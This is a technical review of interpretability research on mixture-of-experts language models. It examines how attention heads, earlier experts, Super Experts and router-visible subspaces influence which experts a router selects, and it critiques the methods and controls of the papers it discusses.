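Next they split each head's output by source token and calculated how much the part from each name varied across the 64 experts of layer 15, the last layer. For A12H12, A13H8 and the other name movers, the part from "Mary" had a comparatively high variance and the part from the first "John" had a very low one. The negative name movers had more influence through the second "John".

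In the figure with these results, the caption lists the panels in the reverse order of their titles. The titles label the three variance maps "Mary", the first "John" and the second "John", in that order, and the attention maps have the same mismatch. The titles are almost certainly correct, because they match the text and a name mover should copy "Mary".

The variance maps closely resembled the attention maps, but this similarity is partly built into the calculation. A head multiplies the value vector from source position $p$ by the attention weight $A_{i,p}$, so the variance of that part of its output is

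$$\mathrm{Var}_{i,p} = A_{i,p}^2\, V_p$$

where $V_p$ is the variance that the part would have with an attention weight of 1. (Li and colleagues do not give this formula.) A head with a weight of 0.6 on "Mary" will have 100 times the variance of a head with a weight of 0.06, if their value vectors are equally effective. The exceptions are more informative. Some heads in early and middle layers attended to the names but had little influence on the last router. Li and colleagues suggest that their influence had faded with depth or that the value vectors cancelled the effect.

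They conclude that heads with a function in the task noticeably influence routing. The influence is noticeable only compared with that of other heads, since the scale for these maps ends at about 0.0006. If a token has that variance and the gap at the cut-off exceeds 0.28, the condition derived earlier guarantees that removing the head's contribution from one name will leave the selection unchanged. They did not test whether removing the contribution changed any selection, and many gaps may be smaller than 0.28.

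The comparison may also be confounded, because Li and colleagues identified the heads by their large effects on the output logits, and a head that writes a long vector near the end of the model is likely to affect both the logits and the last router. Comparing name movers with other late heads with equally long output vectors would show whether the function of name movers affects routing. Such an effect is plausible, because Muennighoff and colleagues found that late routers in OLMoE respond more to the token the model is about to predict than to the one it has just received, and name movers supply the information about the next token in this task.

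### Suppressing a head in a running model

Sub-scores measure only a head's direct effect on a router. In *Decoding Knowledge Attribution in Mixture-of-Experts*, Junzhuo Li and colleagues also intervened on a running model, Qwen 1.5-MoE. It has 24 layers, each with a shared expert and 60 routed experts, of which the router selects four. They used factual prompts such as "The capital of Canada is the city of" and measured performance by mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the correct answer always ranks first and 0.5 if it always ranks second.

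They started from a correlation of 0.68, which the abstract says is between attention heads and experts. The main text instead gives the pair as two experts, expert 10 of layer 18 and expert 59 of layer 20. The first is probably a misprint for head 10 of layer 18, which is on their list of important heads. They also report a correlation of 0.62 between head 15 and expert 20 of layer 23. They do not explain which quantities they correlated or how many pairs they compared. A head and an expert could also be active at the same times just because both respond to names of countries.

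Junzhuo Li and colleagues acknowledge that correlation does not establish causation, and report three further tests. When they suppressed head 12 of layer 19 in the first test, the average softmax probability of the top four experts fell by 54% and mean reciprocal rank by 29%.

This is stronger evidence than the correlations, because routing changed after an intervention. But the paper reports no control heads. Suppressing any head with a large output might disturb the model enough to make the router's probabilities more even, so the result should be compared with the effect of suppressing other heads in the same layer. The 54% drop also does not show that the router chose different experts. In a layer with 60 experts, an expert's probability can halve and still be among the four highest.

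In the second test, they forced the model to use expert 59 of layer 20, and mean reciprocal rank recovered to 85% of its original value. They take this to show that the right expert can largely restore performance. Suppressing the head had reduced mean reciprocal rank to 71% of its original value, so if the head was still suppressed in this test, the expert restored 14 of the 29 percentage points lost, about half. The other half must depend on other experts or on the head's effects outside routing. Forcing a different expert as a control would show how much of the recovery was specific to expert 59.

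The third test used integrated gradients and traced an average of 28% of the attribution for expert activations to specific attention heads. One route that Junzhuo Li and colleagues cite runs from head 13 of layer 22 to expert 48 of layer 21. If both labels number layers the same way, this is impossible in a single run of the model, because layer 21 finishes before layer 22 begins. The route would make sense if layers were numbered from 1 in the head labels and from 0 in the expert labels. The expert labels do seem to start at 0, since the highest layer number for the 32-layer Mixtral is 31, but the paper does not state a convention for heads.

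Even with consistent numbering, the 28% would be hard to interpret, because integrated gradients does not account for the sudden changes when a router switches experts, and those changes are central to the question. The suppression test is the most direct evidence for the claim that attention heads guide expert selection, but it covers only one head in one model.

### Attention can separate the task from its subject

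In *A theoretical model for task routing in mixture-of-expert transformers*, Nandakumar, Xiang and colleagues (2026) mathematically constructed a one-layer transformer that sends each kind of factual question to its own expert. The construction shows what attention could do for a router in principle, rather than what particular heads do in trained models.

The artificial language consists of templates and tables of facts. One task might combine the template "X is in Y" with pairs such as Paris and France, while another combines "X is spoken widely in Y" with pairs such as Hindi and India. The model has two attention heads. The first head's output depends only on the template and how much of it the model has processed, while the second's depends only on the subject, such as "Paris".

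Only the first head affects which expert the router selects, because the second head gives every expert a sub-score of zero. For template $\tau$ and position $i$, the first head produces a vector $v_i(\tau)$. Nandakumar and colleagues choose these vectors to be linearly independent, which means that none is a weighted sum of the others. A linear router can therefore assign any desired scores to each vector, so they set the score to 1 for the expert that handles the task and to 0 for all others.

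The expert then uses both heads' outputs to predict the next word. If the longest template has $L$ words and each table has fewer than $N$ facts, an expert responsible for $T$ templates needs at most $LT + N$ neurons. This bound does not depend on how many other tasks the model handles.

The construction in the outlined proof works only where the template words read so far identify the task, which the theorem does not assume. "Paris is" and "Hindi is" begin sentences from different tasks, but they differ only in their subjects, which the first head ignores. The head therefore produces the same vector for both, and the router cannot send them to different experts until it receives another word. The same problem arises if two tasks share a template, which the paper's definitions allow.

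The theorem also shows only that suitable weights exist, and training may not find them. Nandakumar and colleagues tested this by training one-layer models on sentences about 50 relations from a knowledge base, with five templates and 200 pairs of names for each relation. In a comparison with 20 tasks and 7 experts, ordinary next-word training gave diffuse routing with no clear match between tasks and experts, and adding the usual penalty for uneven use of experts did not produce one. Each task went mainly to one expert only when they added a training objective that specified which expert the router should use.

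All three forms of training gave similar accuracy, so routing by task brought these models little benefit. This weakens the case for applying the theorem to OLMoE or Qwen3, whose developers did not train the routers with task labels. Measurements on those models are needed to show whether their attention heads separate a question's form from its subject.

### Giving attention weights to the router

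In an ordinary model, a router cannot see where a head attended, only what the head wrote as a result. *Attention-Aware Routing* tests the effect of giving it the attention weights as well. At each token, the method takes the weights on the previous $M$ tokens, averages them over all heads, and converts them to a second set of expert scores with a linear map. One version also includes the frequency spectrum of the weights. With a single set of features, the final score is

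$$s_n = (1 - \alpha_n)\, s_n^{\text{std}} + \alpha_n\, s_n^{\text{attn}}$$

Here $s_n^{\text{std}}$ is the ordinary score, $s_n^{\text{attn}}$ is the score from the attention weights, and $\alpha_n$ is a mixing weight between 0 and 1 that the model computes from the hidden state and the attention weights. Because $\alpha_n$ is a non-linear function of the hidden state, the final score no longer splits into sub-scores in the usual way.

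The experiments changed only the routing parameters, and the baseline received the same training but no attention weights. In OLMoE, with the new routers in layers 9 to 15 and $M = 40$, average accuracy over five training runs on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 52.0% to 55.4%. The gains in larger models were less certain. In Qwen1.5-MoE, accuracy on GSM8K rose by 1.9 points, from 53.5% to 55.4%, which was somewhat more than the reported spread of about 1.4 points between runs. In Qwen3.6, accuracy on a harder set of problems rose by 1.1 points, from 78.5% to 79.6%, which was slightly less than the spread of 1.3 to 1.5 points.

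The improvement in OLMoE suggests that recent attention weights contain information that its routers could not easily obtain from the hidden state. The extra parameters may instead explain the improvement, particularly since $\alpha_n$ lets the router use the hidden state non-linearly. A test of different window sizes provides some evidence against this, because the same router design did no better than the baseline with $M = 10$ but raised accuracy by about two points with $M = 20$. Replacing the attention weights with weights from unrelated texts would be a more direct control.

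The results also depended on which layers used the new routers. Using them in every layer of OLMoE lowered accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by 2.1 points on average. With $M = 20$, accuracy fell by 3.4 points in biology and 3.1 in philosophy, but rose by 0.6 in mathematics. Subjects that rely on factual recall did better when the new routers started in later layers. *Attention-Aware Routing* interprets this as a tension between retrieving facts and reasoning. Another possible reason is that mixing attention weights into the early routing scores obscures information about individual words. Wengang Li and colleagues found that the first routers in OLMoE depend strongly on the token embedding, and attention weights averaged over heads do not identify the words they fall on.

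Changing the routers also affected attention. When the new routers started in layer 9, attention to the first token increased from layer 10 onwards. Because the attention parameters were frozen, the increase must have come from what the experts in layer 9 added to the residual stream.

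## The influence of earlier experts and how long it lasts

From router 4 onwards in OLMoE, the outputs of earlier mixture-of-experts layers usually have a higher score variance than those of attention layers. Wengang Li and colleagues report this as a general pattern across their four models. In OLMoE and Qwen3, a few experts account for much of this variance, and some of them keep a high variance through the last router.

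### Whole layers

An earlier abstract of the study, under the title *Understanding Routing Mechanism in Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, states without qualification that mixture-of-experts outputs contribute more than attention outputs to later routing. The final version adds the word "usually" and mentions exceptions, mainly routers 0 to 3 in OLMoE, but also small groups of routers near the top of a model.

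The highest value in the OLMoE maps is for an attention layer. The colour scale for attention layers extends beyond 0.6, a level reached between attention layer 0 and the router of the same block, while the scale for mixture-of-experts layers ends just above 0.4. The finding therefore applies to typical pairs of layers, not the strongest ones.

Part of the difference may come from the lengths of the output vectors alone. After normalisation, the longest mixture-of-experts outputs in OLMoE have a length of about 16, and the longest attention outputs about 8. Since variance grows with the square of length, this could make a fourfold difference. Dividing the variances by squared length would show whether routers also respond more strongly to the directions of the experts' outputs, but Li and colleagues do not do this.

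### Stripes in the variance maps

In the variance maps for OLMoE, the columns for mixture-of-experts layers 1 and 4 (M1 and M4) stay bright across many receiving layers from router 5 onwards, although their variance rises and falls along the way. Li and colleagues call these columns stripes. The influence of these two layers therefore does not simply fade with distance. If it did, their columns would be brightest near the diagonal.

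It may seem odd that a layer's influence can grow after it has finished writing, since its vector stays the same. The variance formula shows how this happens. Write $\hat c$ for the direction of a component's vector $c$, and $\bar g^{\ell}$ for the average router row in layer $\ell$. Then

$$\mathrm{Var}_\ell(c) = \frac{\lVert c\rVert^2}{\rho_\ell^2}\; q_\ell(\hat c), \qquad q_\ell(\hat c) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\Big(\big(g_n^{\ell}-\bar g^{\ell}\big)\cdot\big(\gamma^{\ell}\odot\hat c\big)\Big)^2$$

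The number $q_\ell(\hat c)$ is the sensitivity of router $\ell$ to that direction. Li and colleagues do not separate the factors this way. At a given token, the length of $c$ is fixed, so its variance can rise from one router to the next only if the later router is more sensitive to its direction or the divisor $\rho$ is smaller.

Stripes also appear in the other three models, but Li and colleagues caution that some of these columns are merely brighter than their neighbours and do not grow with depth. Qwen3 has the most stripes. They also appear among its attention layers and in the APS and ANS maps, where the other models have few or none. The variance maps are hard to compare by eye because OLMoE's colour scale is linear and the others are logarithmic. On a logarithmic scale, a tenfold difference takes up only a small part of the colour range, so a stripe as strong as OLMoE's could look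 faint.

### The experts behind the stripes

Li and colleagues then calculated the score variance of each expert separately. Most experts had little influence on later routers, but a few stood out:

| Model | Expert | Score variance at later routers |
|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | M1E9 | Peaks near layer 6 and again near layer 10, then falls |
| OLMoE | M4E14 | Peaks at the same depths and ends above M1E9 |
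| OLMoE | M2E30 | Rises steadily and is highest at the last layer |
| Qwen3 | M1E68 | Very high at the next layer, then drops sharply |
| Qwen3 | M2E92 | Highest of all at every later layer |
| Qwen3 | M3E82 | Lasts to the end at a lower level |
| Qwen3 | M21E69, M22E92, M24E111, M31E56, M33E69 | Generally builds to a peak, then fades |
| Mixtral | M1E3 | High in layers 28 to 31, especially the last |

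These values are on a different scale from those in the layer maps. OLMoE's expert plot runs to 6, while its layer map ends below 1. If M1E9 had a variance of 5 at the average token, layer M1 would have a similar variance unless its other experts cancelled it. So the two sets of averages probably cover different tokens. Each expert's average may include only the tokens that the router sent to it. A variance of 6 at one token in 12 and 0 elsewhere would average 0.5, close to the top of the layer map. Alternatively, the expert averages may include the first token of each text, which the layer maps leave out.

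The difference affects what "persistent influence" means. Under either explanation, M1E9 could strongly affect a small minority of tokens and have no direct effect on the rest.

### Deleting M1E9's sub-scores

To test whether high variance goes with changes in the ranking, Li and colleagues set the sub-scores of each layer-1 expert in OLMoE to zero, one expert at a time, and calculated AARV at routers 5, 10 and 15. At all three routers, zeroing M1E9's sub-scores moved the selected experts much further in the ranking than zeroing any other expert's. The plot's axis runs to 7 places, so the largest value is probably between 6 and 7, out of a possible 56.

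A value that high means that the selection itself changed at some tokens. If all $K$ selected experts stay in the top $K$, they can only swap places with each other. The most they can then move on average is $K/2$ places, when their order reverses completely. For OLMoE this limit is 4, so an average above 4 is possible only if at least one selected expert drops out at some tokens. (Li and colleagues do not give this bound or count the replacements.)

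Variance and AARV share the same sub-scores, and their rank correlations are about 0.6 to 0.7. These correlations reveal little about M1E9 because it is only one of the 64 experts ranked. They mostly reflect the order of the other 63, which Li and colleagues write only weakly nudge the selection.

### Two kinds of ablation

Li and colleagues also ablated M1E9 and M4E14 in two ways. For comparison, they repeated both ablations on M1E18, which has the second-highest variance at router 10 among the layer-1 experts.

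One kind of intervention deleted an expert's sub-scores, which could change later selections, but then replaced the outputs of the mixture-of-experts layers with the original ones. The other set the expert's output to zero and let the change affect the later layers.

| Intervention | Stripe at M1 | Stripe at M4 |
|---|---|---|
| Delete M1E9's sub-scores | Disappears | Remains |
| Delete M4E14's sub-scores | Remains | Disappears |
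| Set M1E9's output to zero | Disappears | Disappears |
| Set M4E14's output to zero | Becomes faint | Disappears |
| Either ablation of M1E18 | Remains | Remains |

Deleting sub-scores checks how the map's scores are attributed to experts. With the original outputs restored, the map lacks only the deleted expert's own contribution, so the result shows that M1E9 accounts for nearly all of M1's stripe and M4E14 for nearly all of M4's.

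Setting the outputs to zero is more informative, because removing M1E9's output also removes M4's stripe. M4E14's influence therefore depends on M1E9. Li and colleagues conclude that M1E9 first activates M4E14 and that both must then be present to strongly influence later routers, which would explain why the stripes begin at router 5. However, they do not report how often the router selected M4E14 with and without M1E9. The stripe could also disappear if M4E14 still ran but received a different input and produced a much shorter output vector.

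### A possible cancellation

It is harder to explain why zeroing M4E14 would weaken the stripe at M1, because layer 1 writes its output before layer 4 runs. In the variance formula, zeroing M4E14 changes neither the vector from M1 nor the later routers' weights, so only the divisor $\rho$ can have changed. Li and colleagues mention attention layer 5 and the normalisation after it as possible causes, but attention layer 5 can affect M1's sub-scores only by changing $\rho$.

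Removing M4E14's output must therefore have made the residual stream longer at the tokens that produce the stripe. This would happen if M4E14's output largely cancels M1E9's. In an example with invented numbers, M1E9 writes (10, 0), M4E14 writes (−9, 0), and all other components together write (0, 3). A later router has two experts with rows (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and the learned factors in $\gamma$ are 1.

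| | RMS of the stream | Variance from M1E9 | Variance from M4E14 | Variance from both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both active | 2.24 | 20.0 | 16.2 | 0.2 |
| M4E14 set to zero | 7.38 | 1.8 | 0 | 1.8 |
| M1E9 set to zero, so M4E14 stays inactive | 2.12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The example reproduces the ablation results. Removing M4E14 reduces M1E9's variance from 20.0 to 1.8 and leaves a faint stripe. Removing M1E9 eliminates both stripes. The stripes would also begin at router 5, because until M4E14 runs, M1E9's own vector makes $\rho$ large and keeps its variance low. Since both experts write along the same line, a change in a later router's sensitivity would affect both variances equally, as the matching peaks near layers 6 and 10 suggest.

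If this is what happens in OLMoE, the stripes greatly overstate the two experts' combined influence. In the example, their separate variances are 20.0 and 16.2, but their combined variance is only 0.2. AARV would also be misleading, because deleting M1E9's sub-scores leaves nothing to cancel M4E14's.

This account is a conjecture. One alternative is that attention layer 5 might write a much longer vector when M4E14 is removed. Calculating the covariance between the two experts' sub-scores would test the conjecture directly, because the covariance should be strongly negative if they cancel.

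### Other texts and other values of K

On mathematical texts, the same two stripes appeared in OLMoE, and M1E9, M2E30 and M4E14 again stood out. The check doesn't cover other models or other languages, since the web and mathematical texts are both in English.

The stripes also persisted at the other values of K, including with all 64 experts active. In that case, every expert runs at every token, so M1E9 cannot affect whether M4E14 runs. Since the stripe at M4 persists, top-K selection can't be the only way M1E9 influences M4E14. M1E9 could still change M4E14's input or raise its router weight, which in OLMoE depends on M4E14's score even when all experts are active.

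The stripes also remained when Li and colleagues replaced the eighth-ranked expert with a lower-ranked one. The two experts responsible must therefore usually rank above eighth at the tokens that produce the stripes, because otherwise the replacement would have removed the stripes.

### Super Experts and massive activations

Some of the experts with high variance were already known to produce massive activations, which are entries in the residual stream that are orders of magnitude larger than the others. Su, Li and colleagues (2025) traced these activations to a handful of experts in *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*. The activations appear in an early layer and remain through nearly all later ones.

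Su and colleagues looked for the experts responsible by recording the largest value in each expert's output on a sample of text. They call an expert a Super Expert if this value is above the 99.5th percentile, is more than a tenth of the model's maximum, and comes from a layer where massive activations form. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the top three values are 744, 540 and 430, and the fourth is 63.5. In Mixtral, the largest value is 5,600 and the second largest is 302. The same experts have unusually large outputs on English, Chinese, mathematical and legal texts, and in both base models and their fine-tuned versions.

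They then skipped the Super Experts whenever the router selected them:

| Model | Super Experts skipped | Average accuracy on nine tasks | Accuracy on GSM8K | WikiText perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 3 | 70.2% → 55.0% | 89.6% → 42.4% | 8.70 → 59.86 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 2 | 60.3% → 43.9% | 37.8% → 9.8% | 6.31 → 10.75 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 1 | 67.8% → 49.4% | 57.3% → 24.3% | 3.84 → 6.23 |

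Skipping the same number of random experts changed average accuracy by less than 0.2 percentage points. With Qwen3 in its reasoning mode, accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 88.0% to 1.4%, and the model repeated itself until it reached the maximum length.

Random experts are a weak control, because Qwen3 has 6,144 experts and most process only a small share of tokens. Su and colleagues also ran a better control using experts in the last layers that output very large values, but too late to form lasting massive activations. Skipping three of these experts in Qwen3 raised perplexity only from 8.70 to 8.71, so a large output alone does not make an expert critical.

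The effect on attention seems to be what matters. The router gives the Super Experts exceptionally high scores at the first token of a text, but scores experts much more evenly at other tokens. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) notes that this happens despite training penalties for uneven use of experts. The resulting massive activations turn the first token into an attention sink, a position to which heads at later tokens give most of their attention weight. When Su and colleagues removed the Super Experts from Qwen3, attention to that position fell by about 90% in most layers.

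Sub-scores miss this kind of influence. An expert that runs only at the first token writes nothing at later positions, so its sub-scores there are zero. But if removing it makes attention heads attend elsewhere, the heads write different vectors at every later token, and the routers may then choose different experts. A Super Expert can therefore have a large total effect on routing across a text even though it has no direct effect after the first token.

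### The first token

Massive activations also change the sub-scores of all other components at the first token. The vectors in Qwen3's residual stream have 2,048 entries. Suppose that each of them has a size of 1, so that the RMS is 1, and an expert then raises a single entry to 500. The RMS becomes

$$\rho = \sqrt{\frac{2047\cdot 1^2 + 500^2}{2048}} \approx 11.1$$

Every other component's sub-scores shrink to about 9% of their previous values, and their variances to less than 1%, even though the components themselves have not changed.

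The large entry, meanwhile, soon stops gaining influence as it grows. After division by $\rho$ it is 45.1, and no entry can exceed $\sqrt{2048} \approx 45.3$ after this division, however large it was before. As a massive activation grows, the router's input approaches a fixed vector that does not depend on the word. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) describes the same effect in dense models, where normalisation turns different tokens with massive activations into nearly constant vectors with few large entries.

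This explains why Li and colleagues report the first position separately. They suggest that attention layers detect this position, which makes the mixture-of-experts output vectors longer and so changes the divisor. They do not test this, but the first token is easy to detect because a head there can attend only to that token, so its output is a single value vector instead of an average of several.

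In OLMoE's maps for the first token, the variance of attention outputs is highest between early layers and nearby routers, and at the last router. For mixture-of-experts outputs, a few sending layers and the last router stand out. The other models' maps show different patterns, some also with stripes.

At OLMoE's last router, layer M2 has the most negative average score of any mixture-of-experts layer, about −6, while attention layer 15 averages about 8 and M14 about 2. The opposite signs suggest another cancellation, with late layers possibly cancelling a massive vector that M2 wrote at the start. This would also reduce $\rho$ just before the last router, which would raise the variance of every component there. Like other raw averages, these have little bearing on which experts the router selects.

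The first token may also explain why M2E30's variance is highest at the last router, even though Li and colleagues do not describe a stripe at M2 in the map for other tokens. M2E30 may act mainly at the first token. Mixtral's only Super Expert, M1E3, has a similar profile, with its highest variance at the last router.

### Comparing Super Experts with high-variance experts

Li and colleagues ranked each Super Expert by its score variance at the next router, compared with the other experts in its layer:

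| Model | Super Expert | Rank by variance | Experts in the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | M1E68 | 1 | 128 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | M2E92 | 3 | 128 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | M3E82 | 2 | 128 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | M2E54 | 55 | 64 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | M3E38 | 7 | 64 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | M1E3 | 8 | 8 |

The overlap is close in Qwen3 and poor elsewhere. The table has no row for OLMoE because Su and colleagues did not study it.

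An expert's rank at the next router does not reliably predict how long its influence lasts. M2E92 ranks third there but has the highest variance of any expert at every later router. Mixtral's M1E3 has the lowest variance in its layer at the next router, yet it stands out from every other expert near the end of the model. M1E68 ranks first at the next router but falls steeply afterwards.

Normalisation could produce the pattern in Qwen3. Su and colleagues identified the individual weights that cause the extreme outputs of its three Super Experts, and all three experts write to entry 940 of the residual stream. To use invented numbers, suppose that M1E68 adds 100 to this entry, M2E92 adds 400 and M3E82 adds 200, and that the entry dominates the RMS. M1E68 then supplies all of the normalised entry at router 2, a fifth at router 3 and a seventh at router 4. If the routers are equally sensitive,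 its variance falls to 4% and then 2% of its first value. M2E92 would remain the most influential of the three, and M3E82's sub-scores would be half of M2E92's. This order matches the one Li and colleagues found, but the explanation applies only at tokens with massive activations.

The low ranks are most puzzling in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, where removing the two Super Experts does so much damage. They may be low because the ranking leaves out first tokens, the position where a Super Expert matters most. *What We Keep of What We Forget* (Ali, Bibi and colleagues, 2026) traced the failure of pruning by selection frequency in this model to a single Super Expert. An expert that handles little besides first tokens would rarely be selected, however important it was.

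Another possibility is a mismatch in layer numbering. Su and colleagues place the two DeepSeek-V2-Lite experts in layers 3 and 4, whereas Li and colleagues place them in layers 2 and 3, although the two papers agree on layer numbers for Qwen3 and Mixtral. DeepSeek-V2-Lite has no router in layer 0, so Li and colleagues may have numbered only the layers with routers, in which case the experts are the same in both papers. If Li and colleagues instead looked up the wrong layers, ranks 55 and 7 belong to two ordinary experts and are not evidence about Super Experts.

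Newer models may not have such experts in the same form. *Attention Sink in Transformers* lists gpt-oss and MiMo-V2-Flash among models with a learnable attention bias, which absorbs attention that would otherwise go to a sink token.

### Explanations for persistence

In an appendix, Li and colleagues offer three explanations for what they observed. They measured only part of what these explanations claim.

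Li and colleagues attribute the persistence of mixture-of-experts outputs to their greater length and to "expert-specific projections", and describe attention outputs as tending to decay with depth. Their measurements indicate that expert outputs are longer, but greater length raises a component's variance by the same factor at every router, so it cannot make the influence last longer. Attention outputs also do not decay any differently from expert outputs, because each router divides both by the same $\rho$. At any one token, a difference in persistence can come only from the sensitivities $q_\ell(\hat c)$, which Li and colleagues did not measure separately.

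Li and colleagues explain the stripes by proposing that later blocks repeatedly "re-project" an expert's output, so that its influence accumulates when it aligns with deeper routers. Sub-scores cannot accumulate like this, because if a later layer copies or amplifies the expert's vector, the copy counts towards that layer's sub-scores, not the expert's. Alignment with deeper routers alone could explain the stripes. Li and colleagues write that their results indicate that router weights are partly aligned across layers, but they do not show a comparison of those weights.

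The third explanation is that top-K sparsity stabilises early selections and so strengthens the links between layers. The paper's experiment with all 64 experts active counts against this, because the stripes persisted without any selection. Sparse training may still have shaped the weights that produce the stripes.

The abstract makes a stronger claim, which it calls "MoE entanglement", that experts that fire in one layer consistently correlate with experts that fire in later layers. The variance maps measure how much a layer contributes to later router scores, not which experts fire together. Apart from the ablation of M1E9 and M4E14, the paper reports little evidence about which experts fire.

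These gaps also affect the design advice of Li and colleagues, who suggest giving more or larger experts to the layers with the most influence on routing, and reducing or removing experts elsewhere. But influence on routing is a poor measure of a layer's value to the model. The last layer has no influence on routing, since no router comes after it. Yet when Engmann and colleagues removed the highest-weighted expert at individual tokens in OLMoE, removals in the last layer, layer 15, raised the average loss by 0.082 nats, compared with 0.018 for removals in layer 1, which contains M1E9.

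## What part of the hidden state a router reads

Sub-scores trace a router's scores back to the components that wrote to the residual stream, but they do not show which information in the stream the router uses. The router's weights show this in part, because the weight matrix has far fewer rows than the residual stream has dimensions, so many possible changes to the router's input have no effect on its scores.

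### Visible and blind parts

Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026), in *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*, use this fact to split the hidden state, the vector that a router receives, in two. The router-visible part determines the scores, and the router-blind part cannot change them. The split starts with a singular value decomposition, which rewrites the router matrix as a product of three matrices:

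$$W_G = U\,\Sigma\,V^{\top}$$

The columns of $V$ are perpendicular directions in the residual stream, each of length 1. The diagonal entries of $\Sigma$, called singular values, measure how strongly the scores respond to each direction. Ye and colleagues keep only the directions with non-zero singular values and project the hidden state onto them:

$$u^{\text{vis}} = V V^{\top} u, \qquad u^{\text{blind}} = u - u^{\text{vis}}$$

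The visible part of the hidden state lies in the row space of the router's weight matrix, which is the set of all weighted sums of the matrix's rows. The rest of the hidden state, the blind part, is perpendicular to every row, so it adds nothing to any score.

A router can read at most as many independent directions of the hidden state as it has experts. That is at most 128 of 2,048 dimensions (about 6%) in Qwen3-30B-A3B and 32 of 2,880 (about 1%) in gpt-oss-20b. The part a router doesn't read still affects the model's computation, because the selected experts receive the whole vector and the next layer's router reads a different subspace.

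In an invented example, a router has two experts, whose rows are (1, 1, 0) and (1, −1, 0). The hidden state (5, 2, 7) has the visible part (5, 2, 0) and the blind part (0, 0, 7). The experts' scores are 7 and 3, whatever the third number is.

Ye and colleagues write the scores as the router matrix times the residual stream, leaving out normalisation. Their guarantee is exact for the normalised vector $u$, but before normalisation the blind part also contributes to the divisor $\rho$. In a router with biases, such as gpt-oss-20b's, a longer blind part could therefore change which experts are selected by giving the biases more weight.

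### The link to sub-scores

The same split applies to the vector of a single component. (The link is new here.) Each expert's row $g_n$ lies in the row space, so for the component's scaled vector $u_c = \gamma \odot c/\rho$

$$s_n(c) = g_n \cdot u_c = g_n \cdot \big(V V^{\top} u_c\big)$$

Only the visible part of the scaled vector contributes to a sub-score. Within that part, the component along the direction that raises all scores equally does not affect which experts are selected. In the example, the average row is (1, 0, 0), so the first number adds 5 to both scores. The centred rows are (0, 1, 0) and (0, −1, 0), so the choice between the experts depends only on the second number.

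Centring reduces the number of relevant directions to at most one fewer than the number of experts. Labzin and colleagues found exactly this number in all four models they tested, including 63 directions for the 64 experts of a fine-tuned OLMoE. With $\tilde v_k$ for these directions and $\tilde\sigma_k$ for the singular values of the centred router, a component's score variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}(c) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k}\tilde\sigma_k^2\,\big(\tilde v_k \cdot u_c\big)^2$$

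A long vector therefore has a low variance if most of its length lies in blind directions, or in directions with small singular values. The formula can also be used to test whether a head or expert writes preferentially in the directions the router reads. In OLMoE, a random vector would have on average 63/2,048, or 3.1%, of its squared length in those directions, so a much larger share would suggest a preference. Ye and colleagues split whole hidden states and do not report such shares for individual components.

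### Predicting the chosen expert from each part

Ye and colleagues ran about two million tokens of web text through six models: Qwen3-30B-A3B, gpt-oss-20b, GLM-4.5-Air, OLMoE, Granite-4-Tiny and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. They then trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict the highest-scoring expert from each part of the hidden state.

| Input to the probe | Accuracy for the same layer's expert | Accuracy for the next layer's expert |
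|---|---|---|
| Visible part | about 99% | about 35% |
| Blind part | about 67% | about 65–75% |

One paper concludes that the part of the hidden state a router reads is a short-lived "control" signal, and that the rest is "content", which the experts transform into the next layer's control signal.

The 99% accuracy is a check on the method, because a linear probe could copy the router's rows. The blind part predicts the top expert 67% of the time because it is correlated with the visible part, even though it has no effect on the same layer's scores. A probe shows what information a vector contains, which can be very different from what the vector causes.

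The figures for the next layer are harder to interpret because the two parts differ so much in size. In Qwen3, the visible part has at most 128 dimensions and the blind part at least 1,920, so a probe on the blind part has many more dimensions to use. A fair comparison, which Ye and colleagues do not report, would use random 128-dimensional subspaces drawn from the whole hidden state and from the blind part.

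Neighbouring routers may read mostly different parts of the hidden state, which is a simpler explanation than experts preparing the next control signal. If the routers' row spaces were unrelated, Qwen3's current router would not read about 94% of what the next one reads. That part would then predict the next expert well even if the layer in between changed almost nothing. Sub-scores could separate the two explanations by showing how much of the variance in the next router's scores comes from the experts that have just run and how much from what was already in the stream.

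The paper's only random baseline is for a different question, whether routers depend mainly on the coordinates with the largest values. Router weights tend to be larger on those coordinates, with an average correlation of about 0.6. Probes that used only the largest 2% of coordinates predicted the top expert with 31–78% accuracy in the layers the paper lists, compared with 1–6% for random coordinates. Ye and colleagues call the large coordinates "causally sufficient", but they trained probes with new weights and did not feed the reduced vector to the actual router. The gap may also depend on how they trained the probes. Many logistic regression methods penalise large weights, which puts small-valued coordinates at a disadvantage unless the researcher rescales them first, and the paper does not mention rescaling.

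### Does the visible part change faster?

Ye and colleagues also compared each part of a token's hidden state with the same part in the next layer. The cosine similarity between the blind parts settled at 0.75–0.90, but it was much lower between the visible parts. They describe the visible part as a control signal that rotates from layer to layer while content accumulates in the blind part.

Much of this contrast could arise even if the hidden state did not change at all. Suppose a router has $r$ visible directions out of $d$, and the next router's row space is an unrelated random subspace of the same size. For an identical hidden state in both layers, the expected similarities are approximately

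$$\cos\big(u^{\text{vis}}_{\ell},\, u^{\text{vis}}_{\ell+1}\big) \approx \frac{r}{d}, \qquad \cos\big(u^{\text{blind}}_{\ell},\, u^{\text{blind}}_{\ell+1}\big) \approx 1 - \frac{r}{d}$$

For Qwen3, these are 0.06 and 0.94, a calculation new to this report. Real routers probably overlap more than random subspaces, since they give more weight to the same large coordinates. Still, the low similarity of the visible parts is evidence that neighbouring routers read different directions, and it does not show that the model rewrites the signal in between. Projecting both layers' hidden states onto the same router's row space would test whether it does.

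Labzin and colleagues compared the relevant directions of each centred router with the same number of principal components, the directions in which hidden states vary most. In the fine-tuned OLMoE, with 63 dimensions each, a linear map from one layer to the next explained 50% of the variance in the router's coordinates and 79% of the variance in the principal components. The map explained more of the variance in the principal components in all four models.

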